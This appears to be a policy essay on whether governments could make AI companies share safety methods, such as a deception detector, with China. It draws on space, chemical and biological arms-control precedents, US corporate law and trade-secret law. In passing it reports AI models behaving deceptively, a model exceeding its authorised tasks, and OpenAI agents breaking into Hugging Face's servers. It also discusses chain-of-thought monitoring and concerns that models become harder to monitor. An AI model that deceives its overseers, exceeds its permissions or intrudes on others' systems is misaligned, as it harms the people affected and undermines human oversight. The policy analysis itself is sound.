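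The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter in a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963. It omitted the Soviet Union's proposed ban on private activity but made states responsible for all their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carried them out. Private bodies also needed a state's authorisation and continuing supervision. American companies could therefore operate in space, and the Soviet Union could complain to the US government about their conduct.

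The rule became binding in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) describes the negotiations from the viewpoint of two NASA lawyers. The Soviet draft contained the rule and the American draft had nothing like it, but the American delegate readily accepted it once the others agreed to replace "bodies corporate" with "entities". The United States already regulated Comsat closely, so the concession was a small one.

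Article VI binds states, which apply it to companies through national law. Companies therefore need permission to operate in space. Dembling and Arons thought that the article required at least some licensing and enforcement, although they admitted that "authorization" and "continuing supervision" could mean various things. Article VII gives states a financial motive to supervise companies, because a state that launches an object, or pays for its launch, is liable for any damage the object causes. Companies gained legal recognition despite Soviet objections. Russia legalised private commercial space activity in 1993, according to Kolosov.

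The treaty did not oblige anyone to share a company's technology. During the Senate hearings, J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked whether the treaty's first article, on exploring space for the benefit of all countries, might force the United States to share its communications satellites. Arthur Goldberg, who had led the American delegation, replied that the article stated general goals and that any sharing would need separate agreements. The Soviet Union also resisted openness, insisting during the negotiations that reporting on space activities be voluntary.

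Klyman and Piliero are right that this treaty gives governments a reason to supervise their companies. A similar treaty on AI could make the US government responsible for harm an American model caused in China. But the US could meet that duty in full without anyone in the Chinese government learning how the deception detector works.

### Inspecting private chemical plants

Only a handful of companies operated satellites in the 1960s, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with thousands of private plants, many of them making chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997.

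The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals report to their own government. The government then declares the plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors. In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the inspectors visited around 240 industrial sites a year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls these inspections rigorous and includes the chemical industry among the models for regulating frontier AI.

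The convention binds states, and each state must pass laws that bind the people and companies on its territory. The United States government could therefore commit private companies to international inspection only after Congress had legislated, which took 18 months after ratification. The Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so the implementing law of 1998 requires inspectors to have either the owner's consent or a warrant. Congress also protected the government's secrets by letting the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and barring inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

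Companies gave up some privacy, staff time and control over who entered their plants. To limit these losses, negotiators developed a procedure called managed access. It matters most in challenge inspections, which a member state can request at short notice at any site in another member state. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. No member state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that managed access works under real suspicion comes largely from exercises.

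Industry helped write these rules. Chemical companies hosted trial inspections, and their representatives met government officials from dozens of countries in Canberra in September 1989. The American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the US negotiators and later lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. Its members had a commercial reason to support ratification, since the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out, and American exporters would have lost business if the Senate had voted no. Inspections also helped an industry with a poor public reputation by giving companies a way to show that they had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

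The result was compliance rather than joint research. Inspectors check whether a plant is doing what its owner declared, and managed access is meant to stop them from learning much more. Governments could perhaps use the same approach to check that an AI company runs its deception detector before every release. A joint study, however, would require the company to explain the details that managed access exists to hide.

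### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol to add them. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft, under which governments would declare certain laboratories and plants and accept international visits and investigations. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft and said that amendments could not fix it. The negotiations collapsed, and at a conference that December the members could not agree on what to do next.

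Much like the chemical convention, the protocol would have bound companies through their governments. It never came into force, so companies made no concessions and received no benefits under it. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and confidential business information. The American drug industry had long opposed routine visits to its plants.

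The drug industry had a better case against inspections than the chemical companies would have had. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a particular strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor could learn about either from a sample or the layout of the equipment. Testing only for listed agents would help less than it does in chemistry, because many dangerous microbes occur in nature, vaccine makers have good reasons to keep them, and a cheat could grow a dangerous quantity quickly and then clean up. Inspectors would therefore need to see more of a plant than they do in chemistry, and their conclusions would still be weaker.

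Still, commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain the collapse, since several European governments with large drug industries supported the draft. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, which included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials who knew of such projects had their own reasons to dislike foreign inspectors, so the government's secrets may have mattered as much as the industry's. The draft also offered companies less than the chemical convention had, because it lacked comparable trade penalties for countries that stayed out.

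Deception research on AI models looks more like the biological case. A company that hid its model's activations from outsiders would also hide the evidence that many detectors need. It could run the detectors itself and report the scores, but outsiders would then have to trust it.

### Did these firms depend more on the state?

Defenders of the original argument can reply that the private parties in these cases needed the state far more than AI companies do. Forethought writes that the US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on American launchers, whereas private companies own almost all the specialised chips used for AI.

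The reply fits Sandia and Comsat well. Sandia worked for a single customer, and Comsat could not put a satellite into orbit without NASA. AT&T was a harder case because it had its own money and technology, and in that respect it was the closest thing in the 1960s to a leading AI company. But it still needed NASA's rockets and worked in a heavily regulated industry, so the government could press it to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new undersea cables. Congress set up a different company to represent the country and let AT&T buy stock in it, rather than try to make AT&T share its existing research with the world.

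Dependence on the state is a poor guide to whether a government can make companies accept inspection. Most chemical plants served commercial customers and needed neither government contracts nor government rockets, yet governments bound them by ordinary legislation. Drug companies depend on the state more, since they can't sell a medicine without official approval and governments are often their largest customers, but their opposition helped to defeat the biological protocol. The companies' commercial interests, and how much an inspector would learn, seem to have mattered more than their dependence on the state.

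The reply is stronger for joint research. The United States could share the results of Sandia's and Comsat's work because it had set the terms before the work began. Control Data and the Natural Resources Defense Council chose to deal with Soviet institutions. No government in these cases made an independent company explain a method it already owned to a rival country's scientists. A handful of cases can't prove that such compulsion is impossible, but anyone who proposes it for AI will need a different precedent.

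AI companies also depend on supplies that governments can restrict. Belfield argues that governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve one to three companies, whereas each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Control of chips could give governments some of the power over AI companies that control of launchers gave them over Comsat.

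The parallel is imperfect. NASA owned its rockets, while the US government does not own the factories that make advanced chips, and the most important of those factories are in Taiwan. Comsat needed a new launch for every satellite, but AI companies can keep using chips they have already bought. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would make less sense if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power that frontier models need. A government that controlled chips could probably make a company admit inspectors before training its next model. It could also require the company to join a study with Chinese researchers, but the company's scientists would still decide how much to tell them.

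## Who carries out, pays for and owns frontier AI research

Like AT&T in 1960, the leading American AI companies have their own money and technology. The argument's second premise, that frontier AI research takes place mainly in companies, is the easiest of the four to confirm. Its implications are harder to establish because they depend on what the companies' owners want and how much they can prevent.

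### How far ahead industry is

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one alone and some of another five jointly with companies. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. The list is not a complete count, because the research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advances on the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. The headline count also understates universities' contribution. Tsinghua University in Beijing had a part in four of the models, and a team that finds a better way to test models without building one isn't counted.

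Computing power is a second measure. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by a factor of 2.7. These figures measure ownership, and the owner is often a cloud company that rents its machines out. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of that capacity was used to serve users. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so OpenAI's research ran on perhaps a twentieth of it. The 80% figure therefore overstates the computing power that frontier developers have for research, but most of the remainder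 belongs to other companies, so correcting for this does not raise governments' share.

Spending is the most lopsided comparison and probably the least reliable. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024. The private figure rose to $285.9 billion in the next edition of the Stanford index, according to Quartz. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion of combined capital spending that year, about 150 times the federal research figure. But capital spending also pays for buildings, chips that serve customers and, at Amazon, warehouses, while the federal figure covers only nondefense research.

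Private funding has overtaken public funding across American research, not only in AI. National Science Foundation statistics show that the federal government paid for about two-thirds of all US research and development in 1964 and less than a fifth by the early 2020s. In the same statistics, the share carried out by companies changed much less, from around 70% in the 1960s, much of it under federal contracts, to a little under 80% now.

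During the Cold War, the US government's funding of contractors such as Sandia gave it control over their results. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who attach different terms or none.

### One company's computing bill

Two government bodies do much of the public testing of frontier models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with companies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and also funds safety research.

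UK AISI has described its budget as about £66 million a year, or some $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives $17.9 billion a year, which is probably too low because the company is growing so quickly. This annual estimate is about 200 times UK AISI's budget and about 1,800 times the maximum of $10 million that Congress allotted to CAISI's predecessor for fiscal 2024.

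Much of Anthropic's bill is for answering customers' questions. If half of it goes on research, as at OpenAI in 2025, that half is about 100 times UK AISI's budget. An institute doesn't have to match a developer's spending, because testing a model costs far less than training one. UK AISI can also use public supercomputers that its budget doesn't cover.

This money is not enough for the institutes to train their own frontier model to study. A government that wants to test a deception detector on the best available model has to ask a company, whereas a Cold War government could test a measuring technique on one of its own bombs.

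### What public money buys

Public money does pay for a fair amount of safety research that doesn't depend on such permission. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers working on how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and acting as intended. Grants could reach £1 million each. The partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business offered computing time worth up to £5 million. In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that Microsoft had joined. The first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries.

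Of the arrangements in AI, this one looks the most like INTELSAT. Several governments and companies pay into a common fund, and the funder can decide before work begins who may use the results. However, the sums are small, and the companies contributed voluntarily. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the fund, a trivial amount for the company that is still useful to the researchers.

The Alignment Project also suggests an option for Washington in the hypothetical case of the unpublished deception detector. The government could pay a university to develop a comparable detector on downloadable models and publish it, instead of trying to obtain the company's method. Chinese researchers could then use the result without going through the company. This would take longer, and a detector built on weaker models might fail on stronger ones.

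### Companies and the party-state in China

Chinese companies also build most of their country's best models. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, and its competitor MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is private and grew out of a hedge fund. Quartz reported $12.4 billion of private investment in Chinese AI in a single year, less than a twentieth of the American total. Those figures leave out a lot of state money. State-run investment funds, known as government guidance funds, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. The state is therefore a substantial investor in the industry, although that sum covers a quarter of a century and can't be added directly to one year's private investment.

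China also has state-backed laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai laboratory trains its own models and has published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Officials could probably assign it to a joint study much as the leaders of the Soviet Academy assigned their institutes. The United States has national laboratories with large computers, but none of them is a leading developer of general-purpose models. For a state-to-state project, the Chinese government could therefore send a laboratory that builds models, while the US government would have to find a willing company or send people who mainly test models.

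The Communist Party influences the private firms in several ways. Large companies have party committees. State investors have bought 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Regulators can also intervene abruptly. In November 2020 they halted a share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the world's largest. Segal writes that the interests of the firms and the state do not always overlap but that there is "little question" the party is in command.

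That seems right about who would win an open conflict, but it is weaker evidence that the party could get a company's best ideas into a joint project with Americans. The party can halt a share sale with one order, but joint research depends on the engineers' goodwill, in China as much as elsewhere. The party also might not want the exchange, because it regards AI as a strategic technology. Still, if the fourth premise is that governments lack power over AI companies, it applies much more to the United States and its allies than to China.

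### What directors owe shareholders

Delaware corporate law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, gives companies much more freedom to do expensive safety work than people often claim. The common claim is that American companies cannot do such work because the law makes them maximise profit.

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. When a shareholder sues over a decision, the court presumes, under the business judgment rule, that the directors met these duties. Unless the shareholder can show something like self-dealing, bad faith or gross negligence, the court will uphold the decision, even if it was unwise, as long as it had some rational business purpose.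 Safety work nearly always has one, because an accident could ruin the company, bring on harsh regulation or frighten away customers. A board that gives these reasons is very hard to challenge.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist. They had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's public-service culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. For an ordinary AI company, the ruling mostly affects what reasons directors can give for their decisions. They may hold back a model because releasing it could destroy the business, but their legal position is weaker if they say that holding it back will cost shareholders a lot of money and that humanity matters more.

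Delaware law can also require directors to monitor safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors for having no system to keep the board informed about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), reasoning that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor safety because it was central to the business. It is uncertain how a court would apply this to a frontier AI developer, but a board that ignored warnings of serious danger would be taking a legal risk.

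### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and removed most of the craigslist problem by organizing as public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects, so they can openly sacrifice profit for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

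The directors don't have to, however. Delaware's statute protects any informed and disinterested balancing decision, whether it favors caution or speed, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public can't, and a government can't sue on the basis of its interest in safety. The form therefore allows directors to choose caution but gives very little assurance to another country that wants to rely on the company.

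Whoever chooses the directors has to provide the rest of the protection. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

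The attorneys general also secured a rule stricter than the statute. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The two attorneys general got these terms because they supervise charities and OpenAI needed them not to object. They had this leverage by luck, and it wouldn't work on a company that had never been a charity. The safeguard also depends on people willing to use it, and when the new structure took effect, the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members.

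Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. A separate class of stock gives the seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on general matters, but no extra share of the profits. Outside investors therefore can't choose most of the directors or outvote the founders on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If so, how cautious Anthropic is depends mainly on the founders' views.

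Founders also control the older companies. Special classes of shares give Alphabet's two founders a majority of the votes there and Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta. Neither company is a public benefit corporation. None of these four developers fits the picture of dispersed shareholders forbidding safety work very well. At most of them, a government would have to persuade a handful of people. That may be easier than persuading a stock market, but it also leaves more to chance, since founders can change their minds, retire or die.

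### The stock market listings of 2026

Even so, shareholders gained a larger role in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In June, Axios expected OpenAI to list soon after Anthropic (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

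Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion and now faces pressure to profit from a technology that its own leaders call an existential threat (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Associated Press). Before the listing, the company's filing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings partly serve to protect a company from lawsuits, since investors who knew about a danger can't easily complain that the company hid it. They would also make it harder for a shareholder to claim surprise when Anthropic spends money on avoiding the danger.

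Shareholders without the votes to replace a board can still sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money, and it hurts employees who hold stock and could leave for a competitor. Anthropic may not need to raise more for a while, since Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. But he also put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at that rate. The payments are presumably spread over many years, and the company expects to grow, but it has to grow a great deal to afford them. Those contracts probably limit how long Anthropic could go without growing more than any duty to shareholders does.

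### Two costly decisions

In the autumn of 2026, companies held back valuable models and delayed important projects for the sake of safety, which contradicts the claim that shareholders forbid costly safety work.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI's owners did not prevent the company from shelving the model in the middle of a close race.

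However, this isn't a very demanding test, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Business customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. According to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, companies and governments are likely to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge what they are getting. Safety will therefore sometimes be profitable for a developer that sells mainly to cautious buyers. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

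Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is better evidence. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, its chief executive announced that it had put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run the model. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

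Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, but on the day of the announcement they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Some may also have thought the delay was good business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, had argued in September that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

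Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. Both assessments can be right, since six weeks may reduce a company's lead over competitors but hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

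So the two decisions refute the strong claim that shareholders forbid safety work that requires a sacrifice. They are much weaker evidence about large sacrifices, because neither company gave up anything like a year of progress or handed a competitor a valuable method. They also show how poorly an outsider can predict what a company will do. In late October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. Within five weeks, Anthropic had announced a delay on its own. Another government would have welcomed that surprise, but a company could also turn out to be less cautious than expected.

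### What competition discourages

If the law permits all this, the most likely reason companies don't do more of it is competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they didn't mention fiduciary duties. A board can lawfully accept a six-month delay, but the company may lose its customers and some of its best researchers in that time.

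Amodei thinks competition can also help safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, though it is plausible where a practice is visible and fairly cheap. It's harder to see it working for a year-long delay. Not everyone at Anthropic was satisfied. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

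Legal and competitive obstacles call for different remedies. If corporate law were the obstacle, legislators could change it, or companies could become public benefit corporations, as two of the most important already have. Competitive pressure is easier to bear when competitors face the same burden. Lifland estimates that if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, as Amodei proposes, fully automated AI research would arrive about two months later. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay it by about two weeks if the experiment lasted throughout the period of rapid automation. Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait so that it also covers Anthropic's American competitors. Other proposals would have the companies agree on common limits, which raises competition law questions.

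A company that shares a safety method such as a detector may permanently lose an advantage, but unlike a company that delays a model, it doesn't lose time. Export law aside, the directors of the hypothetical company could lawfully lend their detector to the joint study if they thought a deceptive Chinese model would endanger everyone, including their own business. They could also lawfully refuse because a competitor would learn too much, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would have a claim against them under corporate law.

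## Trade secrets and state secrets compared

If the company's directors refuse to lend their detector, the US government can try to get it by other legal means, though these are weaker than its powers over its own secrets. A government can release its classified information when it chooses, but it generally can't publish a company's trade secret unless the company consents or a statute allows it, and even then it may have to pay.

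### How each kind of secrecy works

Classified information begins with an official's decision. Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, the information must belong to the US government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. An official with the right authority must also find that releasing it could damage national security. That official can later reverse the decision, and so can a superior or the president. In May 2017 President Trump reportedly told Russia's foreign minister about highly classified intelligence that an ally had supplied. Many officials were appalled, but few lawyers thought the disclosure illegal. (Nuclear weapons information has stricter rules of its own, under the Atomic Energy Act.)

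A company can have a trade secret without any official's involvement. The information must be valuable because competitors lack it, and the company must take reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The law protects the secret against theft and broken promises of confidentiality, but a competitor who works out the same thing independently may use or publish it.

| | Classified information | Trade secret |
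|---|---|---|
| How it becomes secret | An official classifies it | A company keeps valuable information confidential |
| Who can release it | The official who classified it, a superior or the president | The company, or the government if a statute allows it |
| What the holder loses on release | An advantage over other states, and perhaps a source | The property right itself and a lead over competitors |
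| What a leaker risks in the United States | Usually up to 10 years in prison, but life or even death for some disclosures to a foreign government | Dismissal, a lawsuit and up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if it was meant to benefit a foreign government |

The maximum penalties are closer than one might expect, but a company is more likely to dismiss or sue an employee than to involve prosecutors. For a shared safety agenda, the more important difference is who can release the secret. The US government gave up its own advantage when it declassified fusion research in 1958, but if it released a company's method, the company would bear the loss.

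### The Trade Secrets Act

Companies give federal agencies a great deal of confidential information, which the Trade Secrets Act helps protect. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, forbids federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work "to any extent not authorized by law". An offender can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, and must lose their job. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant worked for the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, so the act doesn't cover a company scientist who discloses trade secrets.

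In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that the Trade Secrets Act applies to formal agency decisions as well as leaks, so an agency head can't avoid the act by making a disclosure official policy. An agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that regulation.

### Monsanto and the price of disclosure

The leading case on Congress's power over trade secrets concerns pesticides. Before selling a pesticide, companies had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. In 1978 Congress let the agency release health, safety and environmental data to the public, even where this revealed trade secrets. The agency could also use one company's data to evaluate a later applicant's product. The first company, however, got ten years of exclusive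 use of its data on new active ingredients and could claim payment for the use of most other data for 15 years. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the justices agreed that a trade secret can be property under that amendment if state law treats it as property. They also agreed that disclosure destroys it, because its value lies in the fact that competitors don't have it. But they held that whether the government had *taken* the property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. That varied with the date:

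- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law was silent about disclosing such data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From that date until 30 September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets and that qualified as such. Disclosing those data could be a taking if the company did not receive adequate payment.
- From 1 October 1978, companies knew in advance what the agency could use or publish. Those that submitted data anyway had accepted the terms in exchange for permission to sell.

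Justice O'Connor dissented on the earliest period and thought that publishing those data would be a taking too.

Monsanto would not have been entitled to stop the disclosure even if it were a taking. The Court held that Congress was pursuing a public purpose, although competitors would benefit most directly, and that Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The lower court had therefore been wrong to block the agency. With a suitable statute, the US government can override a company's refusal, but it may have to pay a large amount in compensation.

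The rule for the middle period creates an awkward trade-off for AI. Companies give government testers access to unreleased models partly because the testers promise confidentiality. That promise also strengthens a company's claim if the government later passes the secret on.

Congress could try to copy the 1978 bargain by requiring companies to disclose safety data as a condition of selling frontier models. Later decisions make it uncertain whether it could do so without compensating them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a ruling on licences to sell dangerous chemicals and held that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit the government grants. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, which the state could then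 publish. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a dangerous chemical or ordinary produce, and safety researchers' evidence of danger would presumably help the government.

European law is broadly similar. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and protected by reasonable precautions. But it leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information in the public interest, and laws that let authorities publish what companies have submitted. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report over the objections of its owner, PTC Therapeutics. The agency had first removed some details, such as information about equipment.

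### What Washington could do with the detector

The US government could most easily get the deception detector by asking for it or buying a licence. Congress has not yet required AI developers to submit such methods before selling a model, under a bargain like the one for pesticides. A licence could cover Chinese researchers from the start, which would make the promise to Beijing honest. The company would charge more for that broader licence because it would be giving up part of its lead as well as letting others use the tool.

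If the company handed over the method without a promise of confidentiality, federal testers could use it on other developers' models. The U.S. Supreme Court has made clear that the Trade Secrets Act gives companies no assurance against an agency's internal use of their data. However, this kind of detector reads a model's activations, so either the testers would need the other developer's weights, or that developer would have to run the detector on its own computers and might learn how it works. Internal use could therefore unintentionally disclose the method to a competitor.

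Passing the method to China would be much harder. An official who sent it to Beijing without legal authority would commit a crime. The president's promise at a summit would probably not supply that authority, because under *Chrysler* it comes from Congress. Congress could pass a law authorizing the transfer, but the pesticide statute is a discouraging precedent. It opened safety data to the American public but barred the agency from giving them to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. If Congress wouldn't let foreign competitors see toxicity tests, it seems very unlikely to give a leading AI company's method to Chinese laboratories.

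Washington could still share test results with the Chinese government. If federal testers had permission to run the detector on Chinese models that anyone can download, the scores would be the US government's own findings. It could tell Beijing which models seemed to deceive, and in which situations, without explaining the method. Chinese researchers could then look for the fault themselves, though they would have to trust the scores. But if an American national laboratory had developed the detector, the president could have approved sharing the whole method.

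### How much safety research companies publish

Companies publish much of their safety research without legal pressure. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a joint paper on reading models' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They argued that this text gives developers a valuable but fragile chance to notice bad intentions. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations. In late August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a detailed report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate.

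Still, the companies are not open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall came from new questions and newly included companies rather than from changes in the companies' behaviour. The companies were particularly secretive about their training data and the computing power they used, which are important for building a competitive model.

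Companies can often share safety results more easily than training methods, for commercial reasons. A paper showing that models sometimes lie under pressure doesn't show a competitor how to build a better model. Researchers can often demonstrate the problem on a small or downloadable model instead of an unreleased one. Publication also attracts recruits and reassures customers. A company gains nothing when a competitor adopts its training methods, but it may gain when a competitor adopts its safety methods, because an accident at any company could lead to regulation of the whole industry.

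Regulators of other products have drawn a similar line for decades. The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged lets the government publish safety data but generally not manufacturing or quality-control processes, unless disclosure is needed to protect against an unreasonable risk. In a brief for the government, Lee (1984) pointed out that safety data on food additives were also public.

The line is harder to draw for AI, because how a company trains a model can determine whether anyone can check it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Competitors could have trained their own models on that text, but it would also have helped outside researchers study deception. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind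 OpenAI's Astra model and whether it made the model harder to monitor. To judge that concern properly, outsiders would need to know something about the model's architecture, which is what a developer most wants to hide.

The company could publish some results from the deception detector, such as how often its models lied, without giving much away. It would be more reluctant to publish the features of the model that reveal a lie.

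### The dismissals at OpenAI

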